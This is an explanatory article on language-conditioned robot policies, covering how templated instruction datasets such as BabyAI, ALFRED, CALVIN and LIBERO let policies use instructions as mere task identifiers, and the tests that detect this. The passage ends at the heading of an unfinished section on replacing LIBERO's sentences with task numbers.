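# Templated instruction datasets and policies that use language as a task identifier

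## What does it mean for a policy to use an instruction as a task identifier?

A language-conditioned policy is a trained system that takes an observation and an instruction and outputs actions. The observation may be a camera image, a grid of symbols or a written description of a room. The instruction is a sentence such as "put the bowl on the plate", and the action is a small motion of a robot arm, a step through a maze or a typed command. Researchers build such policies largely because a sentence is the easiest way for someone who cannot program to tell a machine what to do. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes the policy as a direct mapping from observation and instruction to action. This is written π(a | o, ℓ), the probability of action a given observation o and instruction ℓ. The policy recomputes this probability at every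 step of an attempt, using the latest observation and normally the same instruction.

### How these policies learn

Many robot policies learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control, and the recording, called a demonstration, pairs each observation with the action the person took. Behavioural cloning, the most direct form of imitation, trains the policy to predict actions close to the recorded ones. It minimises the sum of L(π(o, ℓ), a) over every step of every demonstration, where π is the policy, o is the observation, ℓ is the instruction, and L measures the distance between the predicted action and the recorded action a. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, supplies 50 demonstrations for each task.

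In reinforcement learning, an agent learns without demonstrations by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. Training increases the total reward it can expect. When the task is given as an instruction, the reward often arrives only after the agent has finished, so learning takes many interactions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) puts the number at millions or billions, and gives this as the reason human-written instructions were not standard in reinforcement learning research. Most of the work it surveyed used synthetic language, which a program generates from a small grammar and a limited vocabulary.

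An instruction encoder turns a sentence into numbers that the policy can use. Some encoders are trained from scratch with the rest of the policy. In these, each word starts as a list of random numbers, and training adjusts only the lists for words that occur in the training data. If "hob" never occurs, training can't connect it to "stove".

Other policies use a frozen language model that was pretrained on large amounts of text. Liu and colleagues passed each LIBERO instruction through one such model, BERT, which turned it into 768 numbers. Such a model may well give "hob" and "stove" similar numbers, but the policy has been trained only with the numbers for the training sentences.

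In a vision-language-action model (VLA), a pretrained model of images and text becomes the core of the policy, and further training on robot data (fine-tuning) usually changes its weights. OpenVLA, for example, is a language model with seven billion parameters that outputs robot actions in place of words. A VLA starts with broad knowledge of English, but how much of that knowledge still governs the robot's actions after fine-tuning on a few sentences has to be tested.

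### Templates and task identifiers

A template is a fixed sentence pattern with slots, such as "put the X on the Y", from which a program generates instructions. LIBERO's templates come from written descriptions of everyday human activities, which were reduced to patterns such as "Open ..." and filled in with objects from the simulator to give sentences like "Open the drawer of the cabinet". The benchmarks BabyAI, ALFRED, CALVIN and LIBERO differ in how much their instructions can vary beyond filling in slots.

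The training instruction is the exact wording that described a task in training. A paraphrase is a different sentence that asks for the same task in the same scene. LIBERO's standard evaluation contains no paraphrases. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* that the usual LIBERO policies learn from ten instructions, one per task, and are then tested on the same ten, character for character.

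The usual measure of performance is the success rate, the percentage of attempts in which the robot completes the task. In LIBERO, an attempt succeeds if the objects in the simulator meet certain conditions, such as the bowl being on the plate. These conditions cover only the state of the simulated world, so a completed task counts as a success regardless of how the policy produced its actions.

That leaves room for a policy to treat the sentence as a task identifier, meaning any label that tells the training tasks apart, whether or not it says what the task is. Both "Put the bowl on the plate" and "Task 5" can serve as identifiers. Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by training the same policy on LIBERO's ten long tasks, one after another. They used either the real instructions, encoded by BERT, CLIP or GPT-2, or numbered labels such as "Task 5", encoded by BERT. On a 0-to-1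 measure of how well the policy learns each new task, the real instructions scored 0.48, 0.52 and 0.46 respectively, and the numbered labels scored 0.50. None of the differences was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues believed that the sentence encodings had worked as bags of words, useful only for telling tasks apart.

This was a small experiment, with three training runs per label and a policy much weaker than current ones. It also doesn't show how the policy used real sentences when it had them. But it does show that a benchmark score can be unaffected by whether the instruction means anything. *How to Instruct Your Robot* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still describes language as primarily a task identifier in most policies that take a single short instruction.

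It is hard to say whether success on templated instructions shows that a policy understands them, because "understand" is hard to define for a neural network. A more useful question is how the policy behaves when the instruction changes but the scene stays the same.

### Ignoring, keying and interpreting

Suppose a kitchen counter has a bowl, a cup, a plate and a stove, and instructions follow the template "put the X on the Y". The training data contain demonstrations of three tasks: bowl on plate, bowl on stove, and cup on plate. They contain no demonstrations of "put the cup on the stove", although each of its words appears in a training instruction. A policy can score 100% on the three training tasks in several ways.

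A policy can ignore the instruction if the image is enough to identify the task. Suppose the bowl stood next to the stove in every demonstration of "put the bowl on the stove", and stood elsewhere for the other two tasks. The policy can then learn to choose the motion from the arrangement of the counter alone.

If all three tasks start from the same arrangement, the image is no longer enough to identify the task, so the policy has to use the sentence. It can use the sentence as a key in two ways. With a whole-sentence key, the policy treats each sentence as a single label for one learned behaviour, and three numbers would work just as well. With a slot-wise key, words in fixed positions each select one part of the task. Here the third word would select the object and the sixth word the destination.

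The policy can instead interpret the sentence, so that other sentences with the same meaning work too. "Set the bowl down on the hob" should then have the same result as the training instruction. Policies can do this to different degrees. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a test set of rewordings for LIBERO that range from "Turn on the hob" to the hint "The stove is still off", and a policy might manage the first but not the second.

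All of these policies look the same on the training instructions. Three tests distinguish them, and the table gives the expected behaviour in the kitchen. In the tests with a reworded instruction and a wrong instruction, the counter is arranged as it was for "put the bowl on the stove".

| What the policy does with the sentence | Rewording: "set the bowl down on the hob" | Wrong instruction: "put the cup on the plate" | New combination: "put the cup on the stove" |
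|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Succeeds | Still puts the bowl on the stove | Does whichever trained task the counter resembles |
| Whole-sentence key | Fails | Leaves the bowl and goes for the cup | Fails, or repeats a trained task |
| Slot-wise key | Fails, because "hob" selects nothing | Leaves the bowl and goes for the cup | Succeeds |
| Interprets it | Succeeds | Leaves the bowl and goes for the cup | Succeeds |

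Real policies don't always fit a single row of the table. A policy may ignore the instruction in some scenes and depend on it in others, or it may use a key to identify the object and the image to determine the destination.

### The wrong-instruction test

The wrong-instruction test detects ignoring. Li and colleagues keep the scene and the success check of one task and give the policy the training instruction of another. If the policy completes the original task anyway, it did not need the sentence. From this they calculate what is called instruction reliance here, the share of success that disappears:

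instruction reliance = (success with the correct instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the correct instruction

On ten LIBERO tasks that require picking the right one of two identical bowls, OpenVLA succeeds in 85.6% of attempts with the correct instruction and 2.4% with a wrong one, a reliance of 97%. This is an upper bound, since a fluent wrong instruction can also send the robot elsewhere. Li and colleagues still prefer using a wrong instruction to using a blank one. A policy may do badly on a blank instruction only because it has never seen one, whereas another task's instruction is familiar.

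*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) gives a clear example of a robot policy ignoring its instruction, which was to put a named fruit on a plate. When the experimenters changed "pear" to "peach" in the instruction and left the scene alone, the policy still reached for the pear in all 10 attempts. When they kept the instruction and swapped the positions of the named fruit and another fruit, the policy grasped the right one in only 3 of 18 attempts and otherwise went to its old position. The policy had learned a location, and the fruit's name and appearance had little influence on it.

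In a related experiment, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a deliberately small policy without any instructions (*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*). On LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, success fell from 95.8% to 9.2%, about what choosing among the ten tasks at random would give. On LIBERO's other three task sets, the loss was at most 11.2 points. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 two-armed tasks in which each scene identifies its task, success rose slightly, from 75.8% to 78.5%. *LangForce* (2026) includes a similar comparison on 24 simulated tabletop tasks, with 44.6% success from images alone and 47.8% with language.

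These results are about the benchmarks more than the policies. They show that the scene is often enough to identify the task, so a policy could ignore the instruction and perform almost as well. They don't show whether a policy trained with instructions actually ignores them, which the wrong-instruction test measures more directly.

### The rewording test

Rewording an instruction distinguishes a policy that interprets it from one that uses it as either kind of key, but only once we know that the policy doesn't ignore the instruction. Li and colleagues note that a policy that is robust to rewording and one that does not use the instruction "look alike under paraphrase".

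In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff (2026) altered LIBERO instructions in five ways and traced the effects inside two current VLAs, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. Both were comparatively insensitive to abstract rephrasing, which alone could suggest that they interpreted the instructions. But they were also comparatively insensitive to instructions that named an object absent from the scene, which looks much more like ignoring the noun. Both still reacted strongly to an empty instruction and to changed direction words, so the instruction as a whole did affect their output.

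A policy's failure on a reworded instruction also needs careful interpretation, because the rewording may have changed the task. Li and colleagues had one language model write their rewordings and another check them. One of the researchers then reviewed the 240 rewordings used in the evaluation and judged that 78 of them, about a third, changed the task. This made little difference to the results, since every measured loss stayed within its original margin of error when only the accepted pairs were counted. But without such a check, researchers could easily mistake a bad paraphrase for a failure of the policy.

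### The new-combination test

The last test uses familiar words in pairings that never occurred in training. *Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) uses four cubes and four plates in four colours, which makes 16 possible tasks. The training demonstrations cover only the four tasks in which the cube and plate match in colour, so every cube and every plate appears in training. Three fully fine-tuned VLAs succeeded in 99–100% of attempts on the matching pairs, but only 1–8% on the other twelve.

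A policy with a working slot-wise key would have passed the new-combination test, so these policies used something cruder, though it is harder to say what. When the fine-tuned policy on a real robot was told to put the blue cube on the green plate, it picked up the blue cube but put it on the blue plate. Yang and colleagues suspect that the image overrides the instruction, since a blue cube always went on the blue plate in training. But a whole-sentence key that falls back on the most similar training instruction would also produce this motion. The new-combination test cannot distinguish these explanations, but a wrong-instruction test on the trained pairs would help.

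The fine-tuning method also matters, at least for one model. π0.5 improved from 8% to 46% on the new pairs when the experimenters fine-tuned its vision-language part with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The same change did not help the other two models.

Passing the test would not show that a policy interprets instructions either, because a slot-wise key can attach a word to the wrong thing. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a coffee-making task with two objects, one above the other, which the instruction identifies by position or colour. In training, "red" was paired with a downward movement. The experimenters then moved the red object to the top. GR00T N1.6, an earlier version of Nvidia's model, followed "top" and "bottom" every time, but when the instruction named a colour it grasped the correct object in only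 5% of attempts, where guessing would give 50%. A score that far below chance means the colour word did steer the arm, but by selecting a movement the policy had learned, regardless of where the red object was.

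## How varied is the language in BabyAI, ALFRED, CALVIN and LIBERO?

BabyAI and LIBERO generate their sentences from patterns. In ALFRED, a program made the tasks by filling a few patterns with objects and rooms, but people then described the results in their own words. CALVIN's sentences also come from people, but the benchmark reuses a few hundred of them thousands of times. Variety matters when instructions are reworded, because a policy can learn from its training data that two sentences ask for the same task only if both appear there.

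### BabyAI

BabyAI is a grid world in which an agent walks between rooms, opens doors and moves balls, boxes and keys. Its instructions belong to Baby Language, a small part of English that Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018), in *BabyAI*, define with a grammar. The grammar builds every sentence from these parts:

| Part | Options |
|---|---|
| Sentence | one group; "group, then group"; "group after you group" |
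| Group | one clause; "clause and clause" |
| Clause | "go to" + any description; "pick up" + anything but a door; "open" + a door; "put" + anything but a door + "next to" + any description |
| Description | article + colour + noun + location |
| Article | the, a |
| Colour | none, red, green, blue, purple, yellow, grey |
| Noun | door, ball, box, key |
| Location | none, on your left, on your right, in front of you, behind you |

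"Put the blue key next to the green ball" is a single clause, and "open the yellow door and go to the key behind you" joins two clauses with "and".

The number of possible sentences can be calculated from the table. A description can take 2 × 7 × 4 × 5 = 280 forms, 70 of which describe doors. "Go to" accepts all 280, "pick up" accepts the 210 that don't describe doors, and "open" accepts the 70 that do. "Put" combines any of the 210 with any of the 280, which adds 58,800 clauses and brings the total to 59,360. A group is one clause or two joined by "and", so there are about 3.5 billion groups. Joining two groups with "then" or "after you" brings the number of sentences to 2.48 × 10^19, the figure Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues report.

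All these sentences use only 31 different words. Each action has a single phrase, so an agent trained on Baby Language never reads "walk to the ball" or "grab the key". The language allows a few kinds of rewording. "Open the door, then go to the key" means the same as "go to the key after you open the door", and in a particular room "the red ball" and "the ball on your left" may refer to the same object. But most of the variety comes from differences in the tasks.

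Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues contrast their grammar with instruction templates because, they say, it gives every sentence a defined meaning. The grammar is more systematic than a list of patterns, but each clause is still a fixed pattern with slots, so it is a template in the sense used here. No policy could store a separate behaviour for each of 10^19 sentences, so a whole-sentence key could not cover the full language. Something close to a slot-wise key could handle it well.

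Each BabyAI instruction has a defined meaning, so a program called the verifier can check whether an agent has carried it out. For "go to a red door", the verifier accepts any red door. "Then" and "after" fix the order of the subtasks, while "and" allows any order. The verifier doesn't prescribe the steps in between, so the agent may have to work out unstated ones, such as finding a key and unlocking a door. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues chose a synthetic language over a natural one because it gave them this control over meaning and an unlimited supply of data.

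Most of BabyAI's 19 levels use only part of its language. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues list the skills that each level requires, and four levels require no language skill. In the simplest, GoToObj, the room contains a single object, so an agent can succeed by walking to whatever is there. A result on "BabyAI" may therefore come from a level where the instruction is redundant, one that uses the full grammar, or one in between.

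### ALFRED

*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Thomason and colleagues, 2019) is a set of household tasks in simulated rooms. It has seven task types, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. A program fills in the object, the destination and the room, plus a second object for stacking tasks. One combination is to heat a potato and put it on the counter top in kitchen 8. The dataset uses 2,685 combinations, drawn from 58 classes of object, 26 classes of receptacle and 120 rooms. For each combination, a planning program given complete information about the room produced three demonstrations from different starting positions, for a total of 8,055.

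Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, wrote ALFRED's instructions. They watched a video of each demonstration, divided into segments, and wrote instructions telling a "smart robot" how to do the same. They wrote an instruction for each segment and a goal that summed up the whole. At least three workers described each demonstration, which produced 25,743 descriptions.

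The wording in ALFRED varies a great deal, even between workers who saw the same video. One worker asked for "a clean rag" on the top shelf of a rack, another told the robot to wash a pink towel and return it to its shelf, and a third wrote only "Clean a red cloth". They used three different nouns for the same object and disagreed about its colour. The third goal also leaves out where the cloth should go, although the accompanying steps mention the drying rack. Human-written goals can therefore differ in content as well as wording, and a policy that reads only the goal may not have enough information to complete the task.

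Shridhar and colleagues had other workers compare the three descriptions of each ALFRED demonstration without seeing the video. If a majority picked one as the most different, the researchers discarded it and asked for a replacement. The discarded descriptions contained mistakes such as "egg" for "potato" or "left" for "right". The researchers settled on three descriptions after collecting up to six for more than 700 demonstrations and finding that each worker after the third added fewer than ten new words on average.

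In *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, an audit of robot datasets, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026) counted 126,005 distinct sentences in ALFRED, 79.9% of the total, with a vocabulary of 2,627 words. There are more sentences than descriptions because each description has several steps. The wording varies even within a single type of step. *DAIL* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning with language, used only the steps in which the agent has to go somewhere, and its training set had 53,442 distinct instructions, including one that begins "Move to other side of couch".

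ALFRED's language is not templated, although its tasks are. The evaluation also uses new wording, since the validation and test demonstrations have their own descriptions. However, this doesn't isolate the effect of rewording, because the demonstrations change along with the descriptions.

### ALFWorld

ALFRED's text version, *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), has templated instructions. It turns the household tasks into a text game, in which an agent reads a description of the room and types commands such as "open drawer 5". It keeps six of the seven task types and drops the step-by-step instructions. For training, it replaces the human-written goals with two templates per task type, choosing between them with equal probability.

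| Task type | One template | The other template |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | put a OBJECT in PLACE | put some OBJECT on PLACE |
| Examine in light | look at OBJECT under the LAMP | examine the OBJECT with the LAMP |
| Clean and place | put a clean OBJECT in PLACE | clean some OBJECT and put it in PLACE |
| Heat and place | put a hot OBJECT in PLACE | heat some OBJECT and put it in PLACE |
| Cool and place | put a cool OBJECT in PLACE | cool some OBJECT and put it in PLACE |
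| Pick two and place | put two OBJECT in PLACE | find two OBJECT and put them in PLACE |

The template slots use the simulator's own object names, producing goals such as "find two remotecontrol and put them in armchair". The only rewording in an agent's goals comes from pairs such as "put a hot potato" and "heat some potato", which it can learn describe the same task.

Shridhar and colleagues kept the human goals for an additional test. Those goals contain 66 verbs and 189 nouns that never occur in the training goals, including common verbs such as "take", "move", "place" and "wash". The noun count overstates the difficulty a little, more so than the verb count, because it includes misspellings such as "cheair" and "laddle" and the separate halves of names that the simulator runs together ("alarm", "clock", "remote"). Some of the other nouns, such as "sofa" and "television", appear in the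 game's room descriptions, so an agent may have seen them outside its goals.

ALFWorld's language is easy to confuse with ALFRED's because the two benchmarks share tasks and have similar names. ALFWorld's standard goals follow twelve sentence patterns, so an agent's success on them is no evidence that it can follow the sentences crowd workers wrote for ALFRED.

### CALVIN

CALVIN has a simulated robot arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, two lights and three coloured blocks. Mees, Hermann and colleagues (2022) asked three untrained people to play with the desk through a virtual-reality headset, telling them only to explore it without dropping anything, rather than to demonstrate set tasks. They then searched the resulting 24 hours of recordings for 34 tasks.

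CALVIN's instructions are crowd-sourced. The paper's main text reports over 400 of them, and the appendix reports 389 distinct sentences, or about 11 per task. The instructions for moving the sliding door include "slide the door to the left" and "grasp the door handle, then slide the door to the left". Those for taking a block off a stack include "collapse the stacked blocks" and "go to the tower of blocks and take off the top one". These differ in vocabulary and structure, so CALVIN's language is not templated the way BabyAI's is.

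A program, however, decides which sentence goes with which recording:

1. It picks a random stretch of 64 frames from the recorded play.
2. It compares the first and last frames to see whether a task was completed in between. For "open drawer", for example, the drawer must have moved out by at least 10 cm.
3. It rejects the stretch if any task was completed in the first half, so that the arm's approach to the object is part of the example.
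4. It picks a sentence at random from the list for that task.

In ALFRED, a worker wrote each description for one video, whereas in CALVIN every sentence on a task's list has to fit every recording of that task. The CALVIN sentences therefore can't mention details that differ between recordings, such as where the block was lying. They are meant to be interchangeable, and the code that Mees, Hermann and colleagues released with the benchmark has an option to draw a new sentence from the list for each training recording.

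The method also explains the paper's much larger figure of 20,000 "language directives". There are only 389 distinct sentences, so each must occur about 50 times on average. The researchers labelled just 1% of the recorded play in this way, to imitate real situations where describing everything would cost too much.

Even 389 somewhat overstates the variety. Of the 34 tasks, 21 consist of seven actions, each repeated for a red, a blue and a pink block, and Mees and colleagues note that the instructions for different colours are similar. If we ignore colour, the benchmark has 20 actions. CALVIN still provides around ten ways of asking for each task, many more than BabyAI or LIBERO.

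CALVIN's test sentences do not occur in its training set. Mees and colleagues describe them as new ways of asking for the same 34 tasks, so CALVIN's standard evaluation tests rewording, which LIBERO's does not. *Dual-Process Atomic Skill Learning* (2026), which trains a policy on six of the tasks, also lists separate wordings for training and evaluation. Mees and colleagues do not give the number of test sentences per task, which matters because a high score on one new sentence per task is weaker evidence of robustness than a high score on many.

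### LIBERO

Liu and colleagues took LIBERO's templates from descriptions of everyday activities in Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos. The people who wrote those descriptions had therefore never seen a LIBERO scene, and only the patterns of their phrasing remain in LIBERO.

In LIBERO, researchers write the instruction first and then design the rest of the task to fit it. They select a scene, specify where the objects start and write the goal as a set of logical conditions, all in one task file. In the published example, which uses a kitchen scene, one line of the file gives the instruction, "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it". The goal conditions are that the top drawer is open and the bowl is inside it. The file has only one wording of the instruction, and all 50 demonstrations of the task share it.

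This method could generate any number of tasks, but the benchmark has a fixed set of 130. Thirty of them form three groups of ten, with limited variation in the instructions within each group. Every task in LIBERO-Spatial is to put a bowl on a plate, and only the bowl's location changes. In LIBERO-Object the object to pick up changes, and in LIBERO-Goal the objects stay where they are while the goal changes. The other 100 tasks mix these differences. A policy trained only on LIBERO-Spatial can therefore ignore most of each instruction, as long as it uses the few words about location.

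Wanna and colleagues counted about 6,500 sentences in LIBERO, which matches 130 tasks with 50 demonstrations each. Only 112 of those sentences are distinct, and their vocabulary is 79 words. Because there are fewer distinct sentences than tasks, some tasks must share a sentence with another task, presumably in a different scene. The instruction alone doesn't identify those tasks, so the policy also needs the image to distinguish them.

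### The 2026 audit

Wanna and colleagues set out to document the language in the data that researchers use to train and test VLAs. Besides LIBERO, they examined four datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a widely used pool of robot recordings:

- RT-1, which consists of kitchen tasks with short commands.
- BRIDGE, which covers a wider range of objects and settings.
- TacoPlay, which contains recorded play with coloured blocks, much like CALVIN's.
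- Language Table, in which a robot pushes blocks around a table.

For comparison, the audit included ALFRED, SCOUT (a collection of conversations between people and robots), and text datasets for training chatbots, such as OASST2. It did not cover BabyAI or CALVIN.

| Dataset | Distinct sentences | Share of all sentences | Distinct words | Compression ratio | Sentences with negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
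| LIBERO | 112 | 1.7% | 79 | 135 | 0 |
| TacoPlay | 403 | 0.2% | 74 | 159 | 0 |
| RT-1 | 577 | 0.02% | 49 | 118 | 0 |
| BRIDGE | 11,693 | 1.4% | 1,189 | 65 | 27 |
| Language Table | 127,370 | 1.8% | 928 | 57 | 26 |
| ALFRED | 126,005 | 79.9% | 2,627 | 5.9 | 22 |
| SCOUT | 8,795 | 39.4% | 1,631 | 4.9 | 122 |
| OASST2 | 39,301 | 93.3% | 35,445 | 2.8 | not reported |

The compression ratio is the size of the text divided by its size after compression with gzip, which stores repeated passages only once, so a high ratio means the text is repetitive. Both this ratio and the share of distinct sentences depend heavily on how often a dataset reuses each command. In LIBERO, 50 demonstrations carry the same sentence, so the share cannot exceed 2%, however varied the sentences are. The numbers of distinct sentences and words better indicate what a policy can learn about language.

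RT-1's language is very narrow by those measures. Its 49-word vocabulary does not include "the" or "a", and a typical command is "move 7up can near green can". The verbs are also unevenly spread across the objects. The robot often has to pick a banana but never has to move one, and "knock" occurs mostly with cans. When an object nearly always goes with the same verb, the verb adds little information beyond the noun.

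A dataset can have many distinct sentences but little variety in its language. BabyAI is an extreme case, with 10^19 sentences from 31 words. Language Table has slightly more distinct sentences than ALFRED but only about a third of its vocabulary. Wanna and colleagues converted every sentence into a vector with a pretrained encoder and counted how many independent directions were needed to capture 95% of the variation. The count was 33 for RT-1, 34 for LIBERO and 42 for TacoPlay, against 86 for Language Table and 159 for ALFRED. Across the robot datasets, the count tracked the number of distinct words much more closely than the number of distinct commands.

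Sentence structure is similarly repetitive in the templated datasets. Wanna and colleagues labelled each word by part of speech and counted the resulting patterns. For example, "Put the purple block on the table" and "place the yellow block on the table" have the same pattern. The most common pattern made up 24% of TacoPlay and 11% of RT-1. No pattern dominated in Language Table, and the researchers recommend that others use that dataset more.

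Different measures rank the datasets differently. ROUGE-L scores how far two sentences share words in the same order, with 0 for no overlap. Over random samples of 1,000 commands, LIBERO had the highest average, 0.38, while ALFRED scored 0.21 and RT-1 scored 0.19. By this measure RT-1 looks slightly more varied than ALFRED, which is hard to believe because RT-1 has a vocabulary of only 49 words. A likely reason is that two RT-1 commands about different objects share few words, not even an article. A low score shows that commands differ from each other, but not whether any of them are different ways of asking for the same thing.

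Negation is almost absent from all the robot datasets. LIBERO, TacoPlay and RT-1 contain no negation and no conditional instructions such as "if you have picked up the apple, wash it". Templates are only part of the cause, because ALFRED's crowd workers also wrote just 22 sentences with negation. They were describing what a robot did in a video, so they had little reason to mention what it should avoid. SCOUT, a much smaller dataset in which people talked to a robot as it worked, has 122 sentences with negation. The other datasets give a policy almost no training on instructions like "give me the apple that is not rotten".

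Wanna and colleagues present these findings as descriptive, and say that existing evidence does not isolate narrow language as a cause of poor performance in VLAs. They trained no policies, and they studied the text without the images or the robot's movements. It would also be hard to argue for a cause from their counts, since a dataset with few words usually has few objects and actions too. They point out that new props and tasks cost money, which pushes robot datasets towards narrow language. If a policy trained on RT-1 fails on an unfamiliar command, the cause may be the narrow wording or the limited range of objects the robot has handled.

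## Why can a policy fit templated data without interpreting the instruction?

If every task has one fixed instruction, a policy can reach the best possible training score by using the instruction only to tell the tasks apart. This is possible because neither behavioural cloning nor reinforcement learning scores a policy on how it uses the instruction.

### The relabelling argument

Suppose each task k has one training instruction, s(k), and no two tasks share a sentence. Behavioural cloning minimises the sum of L(π(o, s(k)), a) over all recorded steps, where o is the observation and a is the recorded action. Now replace each sentence with another label, c(k). The labels can be numbers, nonsense words or the names of rivers, as long as no two tasks get the same one. The lowest achievable loss stays the same:

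1. Take any policy π that reads the sentences.
2. Define a policy π′ that reads the labels and does whatever π does on the matching sentence, so that π′(o, c(k)) = π(o, s(k)).
3. At every recorded step, π and π′ output the same action. Every term in the sum is therefore the same for both, and so is the total.
4. The same construction turns any policy that reads labels into one that reads sentences, so neither kind of policy can reach a lower loss than the other.

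A low training loss is therefore no evidence that a policy uses the meaning of its instructions, since a policy that reads river names instead could achieve the same loss. The same argument applies to reinforcement learning if the reward depends only on the task and what the agent does.

The training loss also doesn't constrain what a policy does with sentences outside the training data. Two policies can agree on every training instruction, and so have the same loss, but differ on everything else. If "switch on the stove" wasn't in the training data, one might turn the stove on and the other might pick up a bowl. *Unnatural Language Processing* (Marzoev, Madden and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem for models trained on sentences from a hand-written grammar. For every behaviour the model should produce, some sentence produces it, but the model's behaviour is "undetermined on most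 inputs". The behaviour on those inputs may still be correct, but it depends on something other than the loss, such as the structure of the network or its initial weights.

The argument needs another condition if a task has several wordings. Giving each wording its own label changes nothing, by the same steps as before. Giving all the wordings of a task one shared label goes further, because the policy no longer knows which sentence came with which demonstration. On average this costs nothing if the demonstrations depend on the sentence only through the task it names:

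p(a | o, ℓ) = p(a | o, k) for every instruction ℓ that names task k

CALVIN meets this condition by design, since a program picks each sentence at random from the task's list. ALFRED probably doesn't, because its crowd workers described one particular video. They may have mentioned details, such as which side of the couch to walk to, that differ between demonstrations of the same task and that a task number would omit.

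### What could still favour real sentences

The argument is about the best possible policy, but training finds one particular policy, and a pretrained encoder can influence which one. If the encoder gives "turn on the stove" and "switch on the hob" nearly the same embedding, a policy will probably respond to both in the same way, even though the loss doesn't require it. This wouldn't happen with an identifier like "Task 5", which has no paraphrases with similar embeddings.

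Researchers have to measure how well encoders do this. *Reference Wording Shapes Retrieval of Robot Task Instructions* (2026), a study of matching instructions to tasks by text alone, illustrates the difficulty. "Grasp the lid and open the box" may describe the same task as "open box", although it is five words longer. "Close box" differs from "open box" by only one word but describes the opposite task.

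Having several wordings per task may also help. A policy could memorize CALVIN's 389 sentences as separate labels, but learning what the wordings of each task have in common may be easier for a network of limited size. The loss still doesn't determine how the policy responds to a new wording, but a policy that has learned these common features is more likely to respond correctly.

Tests on new combinations of familiar words can distinguish a policy that treats instructions as arbitrary labels from one that uses the words, even though the training loss is unchanged. If a task has no demonstrations, a task number is useless because training has never connected it to any behaviour, but a sentence made of familiar words may be enough for the policy to perform the task. LIBERO's standard evaluation has no such tasks.

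### Ten instructions and nine keywords

In LIBERO-Goal, a policy may need only a small part of each instruction. The ten tasks share one scene, so the first image doesn't show which task to do. If the tasks are equally likely, the policy needs log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits from the instruction to identify the task, slightly more than the answers to three yes-or-no questions would provide.

A policy needs the instruction only to resolve whatever uncertainty about the task remains after it has seen the scene. In LIBERO-Object, almost no uncertainty remains, because each target object appears with its own arrangement of other objects. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with an improved fine-tuning method, still succeeds in 97–100% of attempts on LIBERO-Object when the instruction is gibberish.

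Lei, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning*, list LIBERO-Goal's ten instructions word for word. A short program could sort them by going down this list and stopping at the first keyword it finds:

| Order | Keyword | Task selected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | middle | open the middle drawer of the cabinet |
| 2 | inside | open the top drawer and put the bowl inside |
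| 3 | push | push the plate to the front of the stove |
| 4 | cheese | put the cream cheese in the bowl |
| 5 | turn | turn on the stove |
| 6 | rack | put the wine bottle on the rack |
| 7 | wine | put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet |
| 8 | stove | put the bowl on the stove |
| 9 | cabinet | put the bowl on top of the cabinet |
| – | none of these | put the bowl on the plate |

The program gets all ten right. The order of the tests matters because "stove" occurs in three instructions, and the tests for "push" and "turn" have to identify two of them first. The program uses nine of the 24 different words in the instructions. It never checks for "bowl", "open" or "drawer".

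If "turn on the stove" is reworded as "turn on the hob", the program still selects the right task because it matches "turn", although it has no entry for "hob". If it is reworded as "switch on the stove", nothing matches until the eighth test, where "stove" selects the wrong task and the robot puts the bowl on the stove. The two rewordings are about equally close to the original in meaning, but the program succeeds only on the one that keeps "turn". It would also turn the stove on in response to "turn off the stove".

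This program illustrates the argument and doesn't describe any real policy. A neural network combines all the words of a sentence into numbers, and on an unfamiliar sentence it may produce a motion that belongs to none of the ten tasks. But with ten reliable motor skills, the program would get a perfect score on LIBERO-Goal, so the score can't rule out that a real policy does something similar.

Real policies do use the sentence on LIBERO-Goal. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) describes a test in which several models were given the instruction for the next task on the list in place of the original. Each model completed the instructed task in 75.8–98.8% of attempts and never completed the original one. With an empty instruction, each model succeeded in fewer than 10% of attempts. These results are equally consistent with a policy that interprets the sentence and one that matches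 it against a list of keywords.

### What BabyAI's grammar rules out

If all of BabyAI's 2.48 × 10¹⁹ sentences were equally likely, identifying one would take about 64 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for LIBERO-Goal. An agent cannot learn that many sentences as separate task identifiers, so one that does well on the full language must break each sentence into parts.

A policy doesn't have to know what the parts of an instruction mean in English to fit templated data. BabyAI's grammar has 27 options: three sentence forms, two group forms, four actions, two articles, seven colour options, four nouns and five locations. The policy can treat each option as a key to part of the task, so it has to learn only those 27 keys and the ways they combine.

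The relabelling argument also applies to single words. If each of BabyAI's 31 words were replaced with its own nonsense word, so that "red" became "wug" everywhere, an agent whose instruction encoder starts from random weights should learn the new language as quickly as the old one, because it had no knowledge of "red" to lose. Such an agent can learn that "red" combines with any noun, which is a real form of generalisation, but it has no way to connect "crimson" to "red".

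A simpler level that used only "go to" instructions would have at most 280 sentences, few enough that an agent may learn each one as a separate label.

### Replacing LIBERO's sentences with task numbers

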